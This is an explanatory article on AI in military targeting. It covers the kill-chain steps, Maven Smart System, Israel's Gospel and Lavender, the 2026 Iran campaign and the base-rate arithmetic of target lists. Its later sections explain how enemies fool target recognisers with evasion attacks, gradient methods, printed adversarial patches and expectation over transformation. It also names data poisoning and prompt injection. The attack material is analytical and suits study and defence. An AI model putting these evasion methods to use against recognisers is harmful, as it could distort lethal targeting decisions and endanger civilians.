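# AI in weapon systems and the kill chain: how enemies can exploit weak AI components, and whether the practice should be restricted

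## What is a kill chain, and which of its steps does AI perform?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, identify them, rank them and, in some weapons, steer the munition onto them. A typical model does one job, such as spotting vehicles in aerial photographs, and does it well on pictures like those it was trained on but less well on others. An enemy who knows this can try to mislead the model. Governments, soldiers and lawyers disagree about how much of targeting such models should do, and whether states should ban or limit some of these uses.

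A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Each step uses the result of an earlier one. US doctrine lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives "kill chain" as the colloquial name for them. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), refers to a version with an extra "exploit" step between engage and assess.

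Targeting is either deliberate or dynamic, depending on how much time is available. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put the target into a plan. For air operations, this plan is the air tasking order, which covers about 24 hours of missions and takes roughly 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late for the plan and planned targets whose situation has changed. Staff may then have to finish the whole kill chain in minutes. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones, because staff can plan a strike on a vehicle days ahead and a building can become an urgent target within the hour.

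The steps are the same at either speed, but fast decisions get less checking. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual for all US services, a planned target goes through the six steps mainly so that staff can confirm decisions they have already made. A target that appeared ten minutes ago has no earlier decisions to confirm. According to Air Force doctrine, working this quickly compromises coordination with other units, the choice of fuse and angle of attack, and the time to weigh the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Software that saves minutes is most attractive for these targets, when people have the least time to check it. The Pentagon has since revised its targeting doctrine and foresees a larger role for AI in it, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a brief Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

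### One truck, six steps

Suppose an army is watching a town across a front line. A warehouse at the edge of the town has been empty for two years. One morning, a grey flatbed truck pulls up and two people load it with long tubes. The tubes are irrigation pipes, but nobody in the army knows that. The example is invented, but the kinds of software described next are real.

In the find step, an AI anomaly detector searches a series of satellite images of the same place for anything worth a closer look. One common design, the autoencoder, learns to compress images of the site and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, something in that image is unfamiliar. The detector flags the location on a map, and an intelligence analyst decides whether to send a drone. The flag means only that the scene is unusual, and an ordinary event, such as the first pipe delivery of the season, could trigger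 it. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published an interactive account of a fictional strike called *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which cautions that such detectors may struggle to separate threats from ordinary variation.

Fixing the target means establishing where it is and what it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place positive identification at this step, and several AI components can contribute to it. A target recogniser, a trained model that detects and labels objects in sensor data, draws a box around the truck in the drone's video and labels it "military truck" with a score of 0.82. Link analysis uses phone records and social media connections to map who is in contact with whom. A risk-scoring model reduces such evidence to one number for the driver. In the Airwars story, the scale runs from 1 to 10, and the software classes anyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing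 army. A man named Christo scores exactly seven, partly because about 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to that army and he rang its members six times in two weeks. That evidence would fit many people in a town where half the families have a son at the front.

A language model then translates and summarises the driver's messages. He wrote that the tubes are loaded and the crew can start tonight, but the summary reads "tubes loaded, launch tonight". The analyst, who does not speak the dialect, has a label, a score and a summary that all support the same conclusion, so she declares the truck positively identified. However, the army looked for the driver's messages only because of the flag and the label, and she read the summary with both in mind.

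The track step begins when the truck drives off. Tracking software matches the vehicle from one video frame to the next and outputs a continuous position, which a sensor operator uses to keep the camera pointed at it. If the truck goes under a bridge and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the wrong vehicle. Under doctrine, staff repeat the fix step when they lose a track, but this helps only if somebody notices the loss. Air Force doctrine also describes using recorded data to trace a target back to its point of origin, a method US forces found useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. In this example, the trace would lead to a farm supplier's yard and make it look like a depot.

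At the target step somebody decides whether to strike, and with what. Staff check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, a register of protected objects such as hospitals and schools. They also work out how many of which weapon will produce the effect they want, which is called "weaponeering". Software can match weapons to targets. It takes the target file, the aircraft and munitions within reach and a map of the surroundings, and produces a set of options with an estimate of the harm to civilians. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a case in which the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system returns one with a larger blast radius and a new estimate, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the greater risk to bystanders against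 the chance that the target escapes. In the case of the truck, the estimate counts the people near the road but not the two in the cab, because an earlier step classed them as combatants.

Engaging means sending the order and carrying it out. The drone operator launches a munition, and terminal guidance may take over for the final seconds, turning the picture from a camera in the nose into steering commands that the weapon itself carries out. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, or small drone that circles until it dives on a target, could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Cost is another motive for putting AI on the munition. DSIAC (2022), a US defence research centre, lists navigation without GPS and intelligent targeting on smaller,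 more affordable weapons among the aims of such work.

Finally, in the assess step, a damage-assessment model compares images from before and after the strike and classifies the damage, for example as "destroyed". An analyst uses this result to recommend whether to strike again. The first assessment concerns the target's physical state, so a burnt-out lorry counts as a success even if it was carrying irrigation pipe. If developers later add the strike to their training data as a confirmed military truck, they will train the next version of the recogniser on a false label.

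### Where the 0.82 comes from

A target recogniser learns what a military truck looks like from labelled images, not from rules that people write. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main change in military decision software, which relied on hand-built decision trees in the 1970s and now increasingly learns from data. To train a recogniser, people collect thousands of images, draw boxes around the objects and label each box. The model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. It predicts a label, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many thousands of rounds, the predictions mostly match the labels. The model has then found some pattern that separates the classes in those images, which may be the shape of the chassis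 or the mud that happened to surround the military trucks.

For each new object the model computes a raw score per class, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into numbers that add up to one:

confidence in class *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all classes *j*)

Suppose a model gives the truck raw scores of 3.0 for "military truck", 1.2 for "civilian truck" and 0.2 for "bus". These convert to confidence scores of about 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. The confidence scores must add up to one, even when the object belongs to none of the three classes and every label is wrong. A score of 0.82 means an 82 per cent chance that the truck is military only if testers have found that the model is right about 82 per cent of the time when it gives that score, and only while the pictures resemble the ones they tested on. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data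 it receives in use is called a distribution shift. A model that is accurate in familiar conditions but fails suddenly after a slight change is called brittle.

The decision threshold is the score above which the software reports a detection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trucks are military, and consider some made-up but plausible error rates. With a threshold of 0.5, the recogniser might catch 18 of the 20 and also flag 5 per cent of the civilian trucks, which is 49 of them. Nearly three in four flags are then wrong, even though the model classified 95 per cent of civilian trucks correctly. With a threshold of 0.9, it might catch 12 military trucks and flag 5 civilian ones. Most flags are then right, but the recogniser misses eight military trucks. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so somebody has to choose which kind to accept, usually long before the truck arrives. The threshold of seven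 out of ten in the risk score requires the same choice.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select

In the truck story, the software only made recommendations until the moment of launch. A decision support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides; the Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that this definition depends on the operator's role, regardless of how advanced the technology is, and that international forums have not agreed on a definition.

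The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The munition that followed the truck was semi-autonomous. Whether a weapon fits this category depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Just Security gives the example of the American firm Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, though the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Experts also disagree about particular weapons. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U drone can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, while *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, maintains that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest.

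A mistake in the find or fix step can lead to a strike through either decision support or an autonomous weapon. Suppose a recogniser mislabels a truck carrying pipes as a military truck. In decision support, the label goes into the target file, the file goes into a ranked list, and the commander sees one line with a confidence level and a recommended weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has structured the decision before any human enters it, and they criticise Directive 3000.09 for leaving such systems out. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can itself select targets and direct weapons against them. Suppose instead that the same recogniser is in a loitering munition, with orders to attack any military truck within a ten-kilometre square and a threshold of 0.8. It gives the truck a score of 0.82, and the munition attacks. The last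 human decision was made at activation, before the truck came into view, whereas in decision support the analyst, the lawyer and the commander each had a chance to stop the strike.

### What makes an implementation simplistic

A simplistic implementation is an AI component that relies on one model or sensor and on fixed training data, and whose output people or weapons act on without an independent check. The munition in the ten-kilometre square fits this definition if its makers trained the recogniser once, before the war, and gave it a single camera. So does the translation of the message that the analyst could not read, even if a large, capable language model produced it. A risk score that takes the recogniser's label as an input is not an independent check on the recogniser. A thermal camera might provide one, and a second linguist might do the same for the translation by reading the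 driver's original message without having seen the summary. Wood and colleagues insist that a criticism of one type of military AI may not carry over to another, so it is better to apply the definition to one component in one use than to a whole force.

The army in this story misled itself. An enemy can try to produce the same errors on purpose, and has four places to do it:

- The scene: an enemy can change how real objects look or put out decoys, and researchers call it an evasion attack when the change makes a trained model give a wrong answer.
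- The sensor: an enemy can jam or deceive the camera, radar or satellite receiver, so that false data reach a model that is working normally.
- The training data: an enemy can corrupt the examples a model learns from, which is data poisoning.
- The text a model reads: an enemy can place words in a message or document that a language model then treats as an instruction, which is prompt injection.

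## Where is AI used in targeting today, and what is its record?

The best-documented uses are American and Israeli systems that recommend targets to people, though AI also guides some drones in the war in Ukraine. The armed forces that run these systems say much more about how many targets they strike and how fast than about how often the software is wrong. Most of what outsiders know about its mistakes comes from journalists, officers who talked to them, and groups that count civilian deaths.

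### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven's target recognisers marked vehicles and people in the video for an analyst to check. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the work. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, has been the main contractor since then.

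Most soldiers now use the recognisers through a larger platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It shows their detections on one map with radar data, intercepted signals, reports on the readiness of friendly units and, as Breaking Defense notes, social media posts. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a detection, compares the aircraft within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. One program therefore covers most of the kill chain, whereas officers used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

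In May 2024 the Pentagon was planning for thousands of Maven Smart System users at five commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later the platform had more than 20,000 users. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Since 1 October the Marine Corps has been giving accounts to authorised staff at every level, and Palantir's contract is worth up to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Many of these users do not choose targets. The Pentagon also runs logistics, readiness and budget data through the platform (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

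The latest public count of data feeds is from 2024. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 feeds that year, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

There are many claims about the speed of AI targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2025, the then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which develops Maven's recognisers, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting targets both chosen and dismissed.

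There are few accuracy figures, and most are old. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, cites Manson's report that the first generation of Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) gives a similar figure for deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, and adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder the software. Desert and snow are ordinary cases of distribution shift, but an enemy can deploy decoys deliberately. Newer models are presumably better, and CSIS describes dramatic improvement since 2024 but gives no error rate.

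### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used several AI systems in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches surveillance data for buildings and other structures that armed groups may be using. It recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender recommends people. It is a database of Palestinian men whom software has linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

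Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that its AI-equipped targeting directorate produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021. The military had previously produced about 50 a year. The Gospel probably produced only some of the directorate's targets, since the American broadcaster NPR attributes to it about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that analysts had thrown away intelligence they judged harmless, so the system had many examples of targets and few of what was not a target. A model trained on such data has little basis for recognizing that an ordinary building is not a target.

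Most of what is known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that shared the testimony with The Guardian. The officers said the database listed as many as 37,000 men at one point. The army approved it for wide use after a check of a sample showed it to be 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men on it were not militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human". Two said the army usually attacked low-ranking suspects with unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house and killed everyone in it. Another defended the practice, saying that nobody has time in wartime to investigate every junior fighter, so one accepts the software's margin of error.

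The army rejects much of this account. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and describes the database as a way to cross-reference intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. The two accounts differ more over how people reviewed the software's output than over what the software does. A database for cross-referencing can still serve as a target list if analysts spend only 20 seconds examining each target. Without the sample and the review records, outsiders cannot tell how common such short reviews were.

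Israel has also moved target recognition onto its drones. According to military documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026, its Hermes drones carry software called Server in the Sky, which detects and classifies targets and selects the information to send to troops and command centres.

### Why a long list of suspects can be mostly wrong

Lavender's 90 per cent is the share of people on its list who belonged there, according to the army's check. This differs from the share of all combatants that a system finds, which can also be 90 per cent even when most of the people on the list don't belong there. That can happen when the base rate is low, meaning that combatants are rare among the people the system scores. A low base rate is also why most of the truck recogniser's flags were wrong at the lower threshold.

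Take a population of 1,000,000 in which 1 per cent, or 10,000 people, are combatants. A scoring system catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

- Combatants flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- Other people flagged: 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500
- Total flagged: 58,500
- Share of flagged people who are combatants: 9,000 / 58,500 ≈ 15%

About 85 per cent of the people on the list are not combatants. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that flagged nobody would be 99 per cent accurate. To produce a list that is 90 per cent correct while identifying 9,000 combatants, the system could wrongly flag only 1,000 of the 990,000 others, an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, fifty times lower than in the example.

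A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If analysts put all 58,500 people through another test with the same error rates but different evidence, it would keep 8,100 combatants and 2,475 others, so 77 per cent of the remaining list would be right. The gain shrinks if the second test relies on the same phone records as the first. At 20 seconds a name, one analyst could check all 58,500 names in 325 hours. A more careful check, at half an hour a name, would take 29,250 hours, or about a year's work for 15 analysts. An army that wants the speed of the software therefore has a strong reason to keep the review short.

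### The war in Iran

AI played a large and undisputed part in Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits Maven with helping to strike them. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports his sworn declaration that the military used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. According to Stanley, Maven merged the intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and proposed routes and weapons. American commanders say that people made the final decisions.

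The effect on civilians is much less clear. The White House described every target as a legitimate military one, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings. On the first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Hudson writes in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus that Iranian authorities have given death tolls from 155 to more than 175, with pupils and teachers making up most of the dead. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has published no final conclusion. Over the following weeks air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Those figures cover a joint campaign with Israel and do not show which strikes relied on AI.

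Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether software put the Minab school on the target list. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that its use had changed long ago. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the site was also added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame, and called the strike "human error in wartime". Both accounts could be true, because if a database still listed the school as part of a base, software that ranked targets from it would have passed on the mistake even if it worked perfectly.

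Critics also worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The worry is reasonable at several hundred targets a day, but there are no public figures on how long American officers spent on each target in Iran.

### Language models in military use

During the Iran campaign, Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude onto classified networks. Commanders could ask the system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to Klare. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that language models could also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, help analysts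 interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Some of the work is clerical, such as looking up the rules on which intelligence the US may share with allies. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

The Pentagon has since dropped Claude. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department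 had stopped using the company's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report republished by Prensa Libre.

Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead of Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the switch had happened months earlier, and that users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael did not say which tasks each model performs. Whatever the military learned about Claude's mistakes in these tasks may not apply to the models that replaced it.

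Staff across the department also use language models on GenAI.mil, a separate portal where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini in August. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon approved its version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, and TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes it as a day-to-day assistant. One official complained to Vincent that he could not build agents there or connect it to his inbox. This is office software, so the number of people with access to it is weak evidence of how widely AI is used in targeting.

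### Barisha and Somalia

One of the earliest strikes with a known link to Maven took place in October 2019 near the Syrian village of Barisha. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the three men in the vehicle as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

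The software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, but a detection does not establish who is inside. Somebody treated the vehicle as hostile within a short time, during a raid.

Shabibi also looks for a wider pattern in an article that The Intercept published with Airwars in November 2026. According to Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

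| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but that difference could easily be chance, because only about nine of the earlier strikes and at least 31 of the later ones harmed civilians. The increase in the number of strikes is harder to dismiss, because Maven was meant to find more targets faster.

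But American policy changed in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

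The timing also suggests that Maven was not the main cause. Amnesty International dated the surge in bombing to early 2017, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, counted 19 strikes in 2016 using Airwars' data. If the counts are comparable, most of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017, and strikes had become more frequent before the software arrived. In that case, the "before" period also includes months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

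The casualty figures are also disputed. In 2019 US Africa Command maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. By February 2020 it had acknowledged two civilian deaths, while Airwars counted between 71 and 139 since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The minimum in the new analysis is 104 for four years alone, so Airwars has evidently revised its records upwards.

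The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Its main finding, which is more modest than its headline, is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that finding, but they cannot show that Maven made things worse.

### The case that AI makes strikes more accurate

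Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The best argument for this is that software can help find what people miss. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. An analyst who can search all the imagery is more likely to notice a playground or a queue outside a clinic. Software that finds a vehicle everyone else has overlooked, as Maven did at Barisha, could just as well find a family car driving towards a target. The error at Minab seems to have been an out-of-date map, and machines are well suited to comparing old records with new pictures, but the United States had Maven when the missile hit the school there.

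The Israeli military uses an algorithm to estimate how many civilians remain in a building before a strike, a senior military source told The Guardian. It shows the result as green, yellow or red. The source called the underlying measurement "very accurate". Richard Moyes, who heads the campaign group Article 36, answered that the widespread flattening of an urban area is hard to reconcile with claims of precision. Both may be right, since an accurate estimate protects the people inside only if commanders refuse to strike when the number is high.

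The 20-person team equalled a cell of 2,000, which is impressive evidence of efficiency but does not show that the team made fewer mistakes. Lavender's 90 per cent figure comes closer to measuring accuracy, but judging it requires the same figure for lists that human analysts drew up without the software. If those analysts were right only 80 per cent of the time, for example, Lavender was an improvement.

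A fair test of AI targeting would compare strikes with and without AI in the same theatre, in the same months and under the same rules. Armed forces would have to record which strikes used AI, and the American military apparently does not. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted his death as unintended. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used at any point in the targeting, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its chief technology officer had described.

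## How can an enemy fool a trained target recogniser?

A target recogniser can fail without any interference from an enemy. If a model has learned to recognise military trucks by the mud around them, which researchers call a shortcut, it fails when the trucks are on a dry road. New paint, evening light or a lower camera angle can have the same effect. These changes are distribution shifts, and a model that depends on shortcuts is brittle when they occur.

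Ordinary camouflage can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether the detector labels an object correctly and how closely the box it draws fits the object. The detector scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. It scored 54.1 on vehicles camouflaged with branches and leaves, 60.4 on those with netting, and 75.4 on those with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its outline largely intact. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another.

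The branches and nets cut the detector's score by a third, although nobody had designed them to fool it. The researchers then added training images partly covered with plain black bars, which look nothing like leaves, and the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 62.6. Part of the problem was evidently that the original training images included few partial views of vehicles. An army with more than 24 photographs of each vehicle type can presumably do better, but it cannot photograph in advance every covering an enemy might put on a tank.

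### How small changes add up

An evasion attack is a distribution shift that somebody designs, and the altered input is an adversarial example. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change *d* that does the following:

maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), with |*dᵢ*| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*

Here *x* is the picture as a list of pixel values, *y* is the correct label, and *L* is the loss, the measure of error used in training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. The limit *e* keeps each change too small for a person to notice. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a vehicle limits the size of the patch instead, and can change the pixels it covers as much as the printer allows.

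In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a quick way to find such a change, the fast gradient sign method:

*d* = *e* × sign(∇ₓ*L*)

The gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The method ignores the steepness and moves every pixel by the full amount *e* in the direction that raises the loss. It is now mainly of historical interest. Later methods, such as projected gradient descent, take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and usually find stronger attacks. Erukude, Marella and Veluru report in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) that free software packages offer dozens of attack methods.

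A simple linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a picture has 100 by 100 pixels, so the model has 10,000 inputs, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score *s*. It then converts the score into a confidence that the object is a truck, using the formula to which the softmax reduces when there are only two classes:

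confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

A picture of a truck gets a score of +1.5, which is a confidence of 82 per cent. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002 on average, but all 10,000 push in the same direction:

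10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.0

The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5 and the confidence from 82 to 38 per cent. If the threshold for reporting a target is 50 per cent, the software no longer reports a truck, although a person would see no difference between the two pictures.

Suppose instead that the attacker tossed a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it. Most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. This is why a recogniser that works well despite dust, rain and camera noise may still fail against a deliberate attack of the same size. Real recognisers are not linear, but they often respond almost linearly to small changes, with the gradient in place of the weights.

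### Hidden vehicles, wrong labels and false targets

The attack's effect depends on which score the attacker tries to change. To hide a vehicle, the attacker lowers the detector's confidence that any object is there. Woo and Lee (2026) design their patterns this way in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. To change a label, the attacker raises the score of another class, so that an armoured vehicle is classified as a lorry. An enemy could also try to make a civilian lorry register as a missile launcher, hoping that the other side will waste a weapon and kill the driver.

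An attacker can create a false target by raising the recogniser's score where there is no target. An inflatable tank does this by looking like a tank to both people and software, but an adversarial pattern could in principle do it without looking like anything in particular. Even an object not designed to deceive can add to the evidence for a vehicle. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used a model that tended to miss much of the plain roof of a box truck seen from above. A grey square on the roof made the model outline the truck more accurately in 96 per cent of the images.

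Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A false or wrongly labelled object appears on an analyst's screen, and the analyst can look at the picture. A hidden vehicle produces no alert, so checking the software's recommendations will not find it.

### Why an attack is harder outdoors

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the picture after the camera has taken it. Few enemies can get into another army's computers to do that, so most have to change the scene in front of the camera, without controlling the picture that results. A printed pattern, for example, has to work despite printing errors and changes in distance, viewing angle and weather.

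Printing is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the results about 46 per cent less colourful than the originals. They then designed one roof decal using only colours their printer could produce and another using an idealised set. The printable decal worked better than the idealised one against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel, but worse against two of four detectors, which draw boxes around objects.

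Distance matters much more. When one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide. If the pattern is 256 dots wide, roughly seven dots blend into each pixel across its width, and the fine detail disappears. The researchers placed the decal on vehicles in a simulated city and counted how often a segmentation model lost a vehicle that it had found without the decal. With the camera almost directly overhead, the results were:

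| Altitude | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

The viewing angle had a similar effect. Across all altitudes, the model lost 29 per cent of the vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and none beyond 60 degrees. The test used only three vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the trend is steep. A decal of this size would probably not affect a surveillance drone several hundred metres up. A munition diving on the roof would pass through the range where the decal works, but only briefly.

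Attackers try to prepare for such variation by designing the pattern on many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation:

minimise, over all patterns *p*, the average of *S*(*t*(*x*, *p*)) over many random *t*

*S* is the score the attacker wants to lower, and each *t* is a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and printing error. The resulting pattern works in more conditions, but it is weaker in each of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured this loss of strength on 24 images. When they made a separate pattern for each image, the model missed the vehicle every time, even with printable colours. A single printable pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded in 42 per cent of the images, and one with unlimited colours in 58 per cent. A successful attack on one image is therefore weak evidence of what one decal could do for a whole fleet.

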